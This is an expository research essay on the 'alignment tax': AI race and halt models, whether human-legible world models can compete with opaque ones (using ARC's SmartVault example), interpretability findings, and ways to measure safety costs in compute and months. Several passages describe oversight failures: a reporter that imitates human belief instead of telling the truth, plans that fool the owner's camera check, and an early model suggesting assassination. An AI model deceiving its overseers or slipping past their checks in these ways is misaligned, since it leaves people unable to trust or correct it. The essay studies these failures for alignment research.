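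*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes beyond this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate $\beta$. If both race, their profits grow at $\alpha - \beta$, and if both keep to the threshold, they grow at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. With a constant disaster rate $\lambda$ beyond the threshold, both firms do at least as well by holding back together when

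$$\lambda \geq (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

For example, if racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the disaster rate has to be at least 5% a year. Even then, each firm might gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high.

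Selfish firms can therefore accept a delay voluntarily if they believe the danger is great enough. Transparency makes this easier, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn about each other's choices. Real developers can respond, so the later model seems the better guide on this point.

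### Could a halt remove the race?

The argument for competitiveness depends on somebody being free to build the unsafe design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The ban could last for decades, giving researchers time to finish a safe design that would take far too long for any company in a race.

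The amount of computation a safe design needs would still matter under a halt. If a legible model needed ten times the computation of an opaque one, a legible model at the legal limit would only match an opaque model that used a tenth of the limit. That gap would also give developers a constant incentive to break the agreement, so a safe design that needed less computation would make the agreement easier to keep.

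The larger difficulty is reaching an agreement at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At about the same time, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

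Countries might still agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a model in which a country's payoff is 1 for winning safely and $1 - W$ for losing safely, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If $W$ is small, even a country that expects to lose has little reason to prefer a dangerous race. If winning brings lasting dominance, $W$ is close to 1 and a moratorium is much harder to sustain.

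*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a binding rule might add to voluntary restraint. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The White House accord would not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

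A halt is a real alternative to a competitive design, but developers cannot count on one. Researchers who expect a halt to fail have good reason to keep looking for safe designs that are also competitive.

### Strong enough for a decisive task

A safe system might also end the race. Kokotajlo applies this idea to the scenario in which one AI improves so quickly that its owner gains control of the future. An AI built by amplification might be weaker than its rivals, but that would not matter if it was above the threshold for rapid self-improvement. Extra cost might not matter much either, because the first project to reach that threshold could probably attract enormous investment or government support.

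The safe system no longer has to be the best, but it has to reach the threshold before an unsafe one does and remain safe while it improves itself. A human-legible world model might be readable when it crosses the threshold and then rewrite itself into a form that people can't read. A project that gains control of the future is also dangerous if its leaders have bad aims, even when its AI does exactly what they ask.

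A less dramatic task, such as aligning the next AI system, might be enough. Developers might also use an expensive design only in the few places where its safety mattered most. Both possibilities weaken the requirement that the design be performance-competitive across the whole economy, but somebody must still finish the system in time and choose to use it.

### Does the requirement favour cheap methods?

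If researchers drop every safety method that looks expensive, they may never find out which ones could become cheap. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT became much faster with practice, but under a strict early test, the slow first attempt would have counted against the method. Requiring designs to be competitive from the start also encourages small additions to existing systems over new designs, because they are nearly always cheaper at first.

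According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but it may account for less than half of what determines this. Researchers who looked only at this loss would be wrong about a company that rejected a measure with a small loss because it was embarrassing, or accepted one with a large loss because a regulator demanded it.

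Even so, without some competitiveness requirement, researchers could spend years on methods that nobody would use, and doing nothing would count as an excellent proposal because it is safe. Researchers should judge a method by how competitive it might become with further work, and be lenient while that is unknown. If the first version of a legible world model is uncompetitive, they should find out why, and give up only if the cause cannot be removed.

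### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work may have no net cost. Safety work is called an alignment windfall if a company expects it both to help with alignment and to improve the company's finances within about a year. If enough safety work were like this, competition would spread safe designs instead of eliminating them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of whether a safe design must be competitive to be worth building. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This training made InstructGPT follow instructions, which customers want anyway, and cost far less than developing GPT-3. It can also prevent scandals. No company would want to sell the early version of GPT-4 that Nathan Labenz tested as a volunteer, which was trained only to be helpful. Labenz found it totally amoral, and at one point it suggested targeted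 assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress.

The method therefore passes the commercial half of the test. It does less well on alignment, because it rewards whatever people rate highly. Buyers will pay for safety they can see, but SmartVault customers could not tell a human simulator from a direct translator, so they would pay as much for either.

Anthropic's experience suggests a similar limit. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has tried since its founding to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He still believes in building carefully and succeeding commercially, but now thinks that companies must also slow the improvement of their models.

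A safety method that also improves the product stops being a competitive advantage once every developer uses it. If all developers train on human feedback, for example, that training becomes part of the unaligned benchmark against which a safe design is compared. The remaining alignment tax is what a developer spends on safety that customers do not notice. For a legible world model, this could include most of the work of making sure that its labels are true.

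## Why might a human-legible world model cost more than an opaque one?

Developers train an opaque world model by gradient descent. A program measures the error in the model's predictions and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. Nobody has to understand a change before the program makes it. The builders of a legible model give up some of that freedom. The main theoretical argument that this could be expensive comes from ARC's report on the SmartVault.

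### Science and gradient descent

Christiano and colleagues arrive at the argument while looking for a way to train a truthful reporter. If people understood everything the predictor understands, they could correctly label even very sophisticated thefts, and developers could train the reporter on those labels. People improve their understanding by "doing science", which here means reading, arguing, observing and experimenting. Because human scientists might be too slow to keep up with an AI, Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that automate the work and honestly explain what they find.

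Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training assistants able to teach people everything a predictor knows would take far more computation than training the predictor itself. Their reason is that science proceeds by changes that people understand, while gradient descent proceeds by changes that reduce error. These two kinds of change do not correspond, so there is no particular reason to expect both methods to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation, and either could need less for a given kind of knowledge.

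Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shape into which a protein folds. Developers could train a more powerful version of it, or a model that explains step by step why a particular protein folds as it does. They think the model that explains could easily cost much more. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

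The extra computation matters because ARC's standard allows a competitive solution only slightly more than the unaligned benchmark uses. The standard also covers performance, since the finished system must run in similar time and predict about as well as the benchmark. Suppose the opaque predictor takes 1,000 units of computation and developers can use only 100 more. If automated science needs 5,000 units to explain everything the predictor has learned, they will reach the limit with most of it unexplained. The unexplained part might include a fact about transistors that lets a plan corrupt the vault's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who does not know the physics.

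This argument has two weak points. First, Christiano and colleagues concede that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, although they do not see how. Second, the AlphaFold comparison concerns a full explanation, which the vault's owner may not need. To reject a plan, the owner needs to know that the diamond will be gone, but does not need to understand transistors. Christiano and colleagues expect that people could judge possible futures using only very mundane and unambiguous facts. A world model that made only those facts legible might be much more competitive than one that also made the physics legible.

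### Why not avoid incomprehensible models?

Developers might use gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as the behaviour of transistors, and keep the overall picture of the world in human terms. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope in a note and say it raises subtle questions about how the narrow models would fit together and how narrow they would have to be to be safe.

Christiano and colleagues set aside the idea of avoiding broad models because they are preparing for a pessimistic case, in which AI systems can quickly build broad, incomprehensible and extremely useful models of the world. As with incomprehensible plans, somebody would then have an incentive to take the risk of using them. The researchers want to remove that incentive by making the safe system nearly as good. They have not shown that narrow models would be too weak, and if broad models turned out to offer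 little extra, avoiding them would be a reasonable policy.

### Searching for beliefs that people can use

If gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, people might use it to search directly for beliefs they could adopt. Christiano's research proposal, imitative generalization, is based on this idea. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains it with photographs of dogs. In a set of photos labeled by breed, every husky happens to be standing on snow. The developers want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network might learn that many white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky", because this rule fits the first set perfectly. A person would find the rule absurd, and imitative generalization uses that judgment.

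People first read candidate instructions for labeling dogs, such as a description of huskies as large, fluffy and wolf-like, and judge how plausible the instructions are. Then they assume that a set of instructions is correct, look at a single photo and judge how likely each label is. Developers train models to imitate both kinds of judgment. A search can then look for the instructions $z$ with the highest value of

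$$\log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $P(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions, and $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they would assign to the correct label $y$ for photo $x$ if they followed those instructions. The sum covers every photo in the first set. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, developers collect more human judgments and retrain the imitating models. When the search ends, people use the chosen instructions to label a sample of the second set, and developers train a final model on those labels.

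If the imitations are accurate and the search succeeds, the result is what people would believe if they started from their own sense of what is plausible and updated correctly on all the labeled photos. Nobody has to look at more than one photo at a time. The white-pixel rule is rejected because it predicts no better than the description of the dog and starts out far less plausible.

The search could still take a lot of computation. Gradient descent cannot adjust a written text as it adjusts a network's numbers, and a text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long. Diagrams might help people follow instructions about dogs, but Barnes thinks it is much less clear how to help them follow instructions about protein folding. One alternative is to let $z$ be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. People could then leave low-level parts, such as edge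 detectors, as black boxes. But a note mislabeling the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the first set perfectly. Barnes hopes people would reject it after seeing that the dog's ears, tail and coat had no effect on the detector.

Christiano and colleagues grant that all of this might work within the benchmark's budget, but argue that ontology mismatch could still make it fail. In the SmartVault, they hope the search would add a theory of transistors to people's beliefs and leave their ideas of diamonds and robbers alone. But the most predictive set of beliefs might not mention diamonds or robbers. Or it might keep the words but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then use their new beliefs to predict the camera footage, but not to tell whether the diamond was there.

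The plausibility term offers limited protection against this. Suppose people find an alien world model a billion times less plausible than a familiar one, but it assigns a 1% higher probability to each new observation. The alien model's log score starts $\ln 10^9 \approx 20.7$ below the familiar model's and gains $\ln 1.01 \approx 0.01$ on it per observation, so it is higher after about 2,100 observations, which a camera could record as frames in a couple of minutes.

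### Paying only for a translation

To get a predictive model they understand, people could let gradient descent find one and then study it, rather than discover it through science. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of a simulation we live in. Civilization might take tens of thousands of years to work out the simulation's rules from the inside, but with the code, people might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to ordinary things.

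Making the model legible would then require translating its concepts into ours, which is harder the more they differ. If a predictor worked with rigid bodies, a short program could probably find the people in a room. The program would be longer if the predictor worked with molecules, and longer still with atoms and then physical fields. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the footage, does not need to grow in this way because its size depends on the human's picture of the world. For a large enough predictor, the truthful translator could therefore be more complicated than the human simulator, and a training method that favours simplicity would select the simulator. In the worst cases Christiano and colleagues consider, identifying a familiar concept inside the predictor takes something more complicated than the predictor itself.

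### Reasons to expect familiar concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the premise that a good predictor might have no use for human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will learn roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In a gas, for example, molecules collide so often that their exact positions soon stop mattering to anything far away. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, carry most of the information useful at a distance. Similarly, almost nothing outside the vault depends on the exact arrangement of the diamond's atoms, but a lot depends on where the diamond is. A predictor with limited computing power would benefit from tracking the diamond's location, and the translation into human concepts would be short.

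The hypothesis is most convincing for things like diamonds, which people already describe well. Christiano and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an AI makes long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Those principles might also be natural in Wentworth's sense, and people might not have discovered them yet.

Some evidence suggests that different networks converge on similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by checking whether they treat the same examples as similar to each other. Agreement was higher among more capable models but still low, at about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong. Networks could also converge on concepts that people lack, so the result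 is better evidence that one translation might work for many networks than that the translation would be short.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a readable model doesn't have to predict less well than an opaque one. Many problems have a large number of different models that are about equally accurate, and she reasons that a large set of such models probably includes some that people can understand. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

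By this argument, a good readable model may exist, but developers still have to find it. Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard, so a readable model that is just as accurate might still be expensive to train. The evidence is also strongest for data that people have already organised into meaningful columns, such as age. A camera in the SmartVault records pixels, so a world model has to learn the meaningful quantities by itself.

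### Are neurons readable already?

Until recently, researchers who looked inside networks saw little reason for optimism about understanding them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons, a network's basic internal units, were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, so reading the first network takes extra compute.

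Nick Cammarata, who helped to discover those early examples and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons seem to start with one idea and extend to related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

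Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

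Cammarata's work on Inception v1 bears most directly on cost. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural changes that engineers had designed to help deep networks learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If this holds more widely, ordinary engineering makes networks more readable at no extra cost, and the unaligned benchmark would already have much of the legibility. However, an image classifier is very different from a world model.

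Other researchers have found similar signs in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features from a sparse autoencoder, so researchers may not need the autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and adds the name "John" for both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

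Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Checking one belief might therefore require reading many neurons and working out their combined effect.

### How much would people have to read?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how many neurons a model needs at once. The model it studies passes each token (a word or part of a word) to a few specialised subnetworks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

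inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These figures imply that the total number of neurons grew about 35-fold, so the amount to read grew more slowly than the model. That is encouraging under ARC's standard, which prefers extra costs that grow more slowly than the benchmark's. It would still be a lot of reading, and a count of neurons does not include the effort of understanding how they interact.

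Accounting for how a model's readable parts interact may take more resources than making the parts readable. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an attempt to write out every direct connection between the readable parts of a model with 2.9 million parameters, which produced about 331 million connections. Many were useless or harmful accidents of compression, such as one that promoted the ending "utions" after "IN", a sequence that never occurs in the training data. Removing the least effective 85% caused only a modest loss of accuracy but left about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of parts would shorten the description, but for now even a tiny model with readable parts has no short readable description as a whole.

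Some researchers doubt that the parts are as readable as they look. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron does unless it is more convincing than the labels the same method gives to neurons in a random network. Tests that switch neurons off, as Shone and Dunlap's do, provide stronger evidence than labels alone, though Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal methods can mislead.

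*Media Monitor* also reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right if they measure different things, just as a person can know what most of the words in a book mean without following its argument.

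### A worst case is not a forecast

Christiano and colleagues develop their argument as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which it fails. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. They use this demanding test because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

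In this game, calling a large loss of competitiveness "plausible" means that nobody has ruled it out. Christiano and colleagues also call it plausible that AI systems will think in familiar concepts, but say they don't know enough to be confident. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that their problem can be solved even in the worst case. Their argument gives developers a reason not to count on legible models being competitive, but it does not predict that they will be much less competitive.

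Cammarata's percentages are closer to a forecast, because they describe existing models. They are evidence against the premise that networks are full of alien concepts, which Wentworth disputes on more theoretical grounds. Both are compatible with the claim that science takes more resources than gradient descent to discover things. But that claim matters less if networks already use concepts that people recognise, because people can then read what gradient descent has found.

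A forecast also has to consider how much effort people will put into interpreting neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the networks' mechanisms, but it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity. Lindsey does not say the team changed its focus because full understanding is impossible. But if other teams make the same choice, a fully legible model will take longer to arrive, and that delay counts against its training competitiveness.

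Revealing most bad plans may not be enough to protect the SmartVault's diamond. Suppose the readable part of the world model reveals 97% of the plans that would lose the diamond. An owner who checked one randomly chosen bad plan would nearly always catch it. But the vault searches through many plans, and if 1,000 of them are bad, about 30 will pass the check. If one of those has the best-looking footage, the search will choose it. To catch the remaining 3%, the owner would have to make the rest of the model readable too, which could take more work than the first part if it contains the concepts furthest from our own.

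## In what units can the cost of a safe design be stated?

The SmartVault's owner would want to know the cost of making its last few concepts readable before doing so. The first measurements of an alignment tax were in points lost on standard tests. Leike recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the first version of OpenAI's InstructGPT lost points on some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing data from the model's original training into its later training removed most of the loss.

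Askell and colleagues' finding that the tax is small for larger models was about Anthropic's 2021 assistant, a language model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, summarises later experiments in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Researchers still use this kind of measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards.

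Test scores are easy to collect, but a point on one test may matter much more than a point on another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts autopilots, for which only the last fraction of a percent may matter, with scientific breakthroughs, for which any success rate above zero could be transformative. An autopilot that makes the right choice 99% of the time instead of 99.9% scores less than one point lower but makes ten times as many mistakes. A research system that succeeds in 1% of its attempts instead of 2% scores a full point lower but might still transform its field.

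Combining many tests into one index does not solve this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index by assuming that test scores rise along an S-shaped curve as models become more capable. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Lewis points out that these distances depend on the assumed curve, and that other curves can fit the data just as well.

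Scores are more reliable for ranking models, or for finding two that perform equally well, than for measuring how far apart models are. Researchers can therefore state the cost of a constrained design as the extra compute or months it needs to match the benchmark model's score. They can tell when two scores are equal without knowing what each point is worth.

### Extra training compute

The compute-equivalent cost, $k$, is the factor by which compute must rise for the constrained design to match the unconstrained one. One way to estimate it uses a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as its resources grow. A common form is

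$$L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-b}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is training compute. $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because some of the data is unpredictable. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to real models. The excess loss, $aC^{-b}$, is the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

Suppose a constraint raises $a$ to $a_s$ but does not change $L_0$ or $b$. With the same compute, the constrained model has an excess loss of $E_s = a_sC^{-b}$ and the unconstrained one has $E_u = aC^{-b}$. The constrained model catches up when its compute reaches $kC$, where

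$$a_s(kC)^{-b} = aC^{-b}.$$

This gives $k^b = a_s/a$, which is also the ratio of the two excess losses, so

$$k = \left(\frac{E_s}{E_u}\right)^{1/b}.$$

When $b$ is small, making up for a slightly higher loss can take much more compute. If $b$ is 0.05, doubling the compute removes only about 3.4% of the excess loss. A constrained model with 5% more excess loss would need $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65, times the compute. With 10% more it would need 6.7 times, and with 25% more about 87 times. If $b$ were 0.1, the model with 5% more would need only 1.6 times the compute.

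The estimate also depends on $L_0$. Suppose the unconstrained model's loss is 2.0 and $L_0$ is 1.5, so the excess loss is 0.5. A 3% increase in total loss is 0.06, which is 12% of the excess loss, so $k$ is about 9.6 if $b$ is 0.05. Putting 3% into the formula by mistake would give 1.8.

Canale's definition of the capability cost adds that researchers must measure it at a fixed level of safety. Otherwise, a developer could lower the measured cost by making the design less safe.

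### Compute-equivalent gain as a cost

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, faced the same problem of comparing tests when they studied improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model that used training compute $C$, without the improvement.
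2. Measure the performance of a model that used the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well as the improved one.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

For example, Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools such as a calculator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests tool use helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. They give only a minimum because they relied on published scores and did not train a model that exactly matched Toolformer.

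The same steps can measure the cost of a constraint. The constrained model performs worse, so $C'$ is smaller than $C$, and the cost is $C/C'$. If a legible vault predictor that used 1,000 units of compute predicts as well as an opaque one that used 200, the cost of legibility is a factor of five. If an opaque predictor that used 100 units still predicts better than the legible one, the cost is more than a factor of ten.

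This method works with any test, but it needs unconstrained models of several sizes for comparison. It also measures how much *less* compute the opaque design needs to match the legible one, rather than how much *more* the legible design needs to match the opaque one. The two factors are equal if the constraint raises $a$ and changes nothing else, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

Neither factor includes the cost of labour. Davidson and colleagues leave it out when they estimate what improvements cost, but it could be a large part of the cost of a legible model. A predictor might need no extra compute but require a hundred specialists to check labels.

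### Extra computation at run time

A weaker model can sometimes make up for lost ability by using more compute each time it runs. Leike proposes using this extra compute to measure the performance tax, so if an aligned model needs $T$% more inference compute to perform as well as the unaligned one, the tax is $T$%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a scoring system picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 has a tax of 100%, because it writes two answers for every task instead of one.

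Leike's second example contains a small mistake. He calculates the tax for using best-of-4 on 10% of tasks as 40%, multiplying four answers by 10%. But the model would have written one of those four answers anyway, so by his own convention the tax is 30%. For 100 tasks, the model would write 130 answers instead of 100.

Some methods use extra inference compute to align a model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers a language model as it writes, intervening at about 20% of tokens. The method matches best-of-8 with about twice the compute of ordinary generation, a tax of roughly 100%, compared with 700% for best-of-8. If the steering also made the model less capable, the compute needed to recover that ability would add to the tax.

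The more a system runs, the more an inference tax matters relative to extra training compute. Suppose a developer expects to use three times as much compute running a system as training it. Doubling the training compute would add one training run's worth, and a 30% inference tax would add 0.9 of a run, which is about the same amount. For a vault that makes one plan a day, a high inference tax might hardly matter.

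### Months behind

Hubinger's test of training competitiveness depends on a developer's lead, which people usually give in months. To convert $k$ into months, we need the growth rate of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it grows by $g^{m/12}$ in $m$ months. A constrained design is $m$ months behind when this equals $k$, so its capability lag is

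$$m = \frac{12\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

If $g$ is 10, a cost factor of 100 corresponds to a lag of 24 months, and the factor of 2.65 from the scaling-law example corresponds to a lag of about five months.

Estimates of $g$ range from about 10 to more than 30. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from larger investments and 3 from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10. The figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) imply 10 to 30, because training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a factor of more than 10 from pretraining alone. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add another factor of three, which would make $g$ more than 30.

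Algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of $g$. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that would put $g$ between 15 and 300. A cost factor of 100 would then be a lag of about 20 months if $g$ is 15, and less than 10 months if it is 300.

Progress has also sped up recently, so the older estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,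 so outsiders cannot fully check this estimate.

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the speed of progress squares $g$. An earlier value of 10 would become 100, and a design with a cost factor of 100 would lag by 12 months instead of 24. With METR's range, that lag would be between 8 and about 18 months. For late 2026, a $g$ between 30 and 100 therefore seems more plausible than 10.

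| Compute-equivalent cost $k$ | Lag if $g = 10$ | Lag if $g = 30$ | Lag if $g = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 1.8 months |
| 2.65 | 5.1 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 8.1 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 16.2 months | 12 months |

The nine-month lead at the top of Greenblatt's range for a single company would make up for a cost factor of 5.6 if $g$ is 10, or about 32 if $g$ is 100. When progress is faster, the same cost factor causes a shorter delay, but each month of delay is a larger disadvantage.

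### Lag from time horizons

METR also measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the unconstrained design has a horizon of $H_u$ and the constrained one has a horizon of $H_s$, the lag in months is

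$$m = 3.6\,\log_2\left(\frac{H_u}{H_s}\right).$$

A constrained design with half the benchmark's time horizon is 3.6 months behind, one with a quarter is 7.2 months behind, and one with a tenth is about a year behind. These lags would have been longer a few years ago. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, so a design with half the horizon would have been more than six months behind.

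The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that error affected only one of the two designs, it would change the estimated lag by more than four months. Researchers can avoid most of this error by testing both designs on the same tasks, because an error that affects both equally cancels out.

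The formula also assumes that every doubling of the horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold gap between two designs' horizons could therefore represent very different amounts of progress, depending on where the gap falls.

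A simpler method is to look up when an unconstrained model first matched the constrained design's score. If a legible model released today performs as well as the best opaque model from last March, its lag is the number of months since then. This method doesn't require a growth rate, but it can only measure the lag of a design that somebody has already built. It also depends on release dates, so if a developer keeps its best opaque model private, a comparison with public models will make the legible one look closer to the frontier than it is.

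### When the cost changes with scale

A single cost factor $k$ applies only at the scale where researchers measured it. Suppose the benchmark's excess loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$ but a legible design's falls only as $C^{-0.04}$, where $C$ is compute and the two perform equally well at $C = 1$. To match the benchmark at compute $C$, the legible design needs $C^{1.25}$, so $k = C^{0.25}$. It needs ten times the benchmark's compute at 10,000 times the starting scale, and a hundred times as much at 100 million times.

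The reversed compute-equivalent gain gives lower cost factors here. The opaque design needs only $C^{0.8}$ units of compute to match a legible one that used $C$, so the factors at these scales would be 6.3 and 40. Anyone reporting a cost factor should therefore specify which design's compute would have to change.

Canale measures how the compute needed for safety training depends on model size. For text classifiers from the Pythia family of language models, the compute needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with the 0.6 power of model size, so a model a hundred times larger would need about 16 times as much. In a family of general-purpose language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The result for flattery, where a model agrees with its user too readily, was too uncertain to show whether the compute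 needed grew more slowly than model size.

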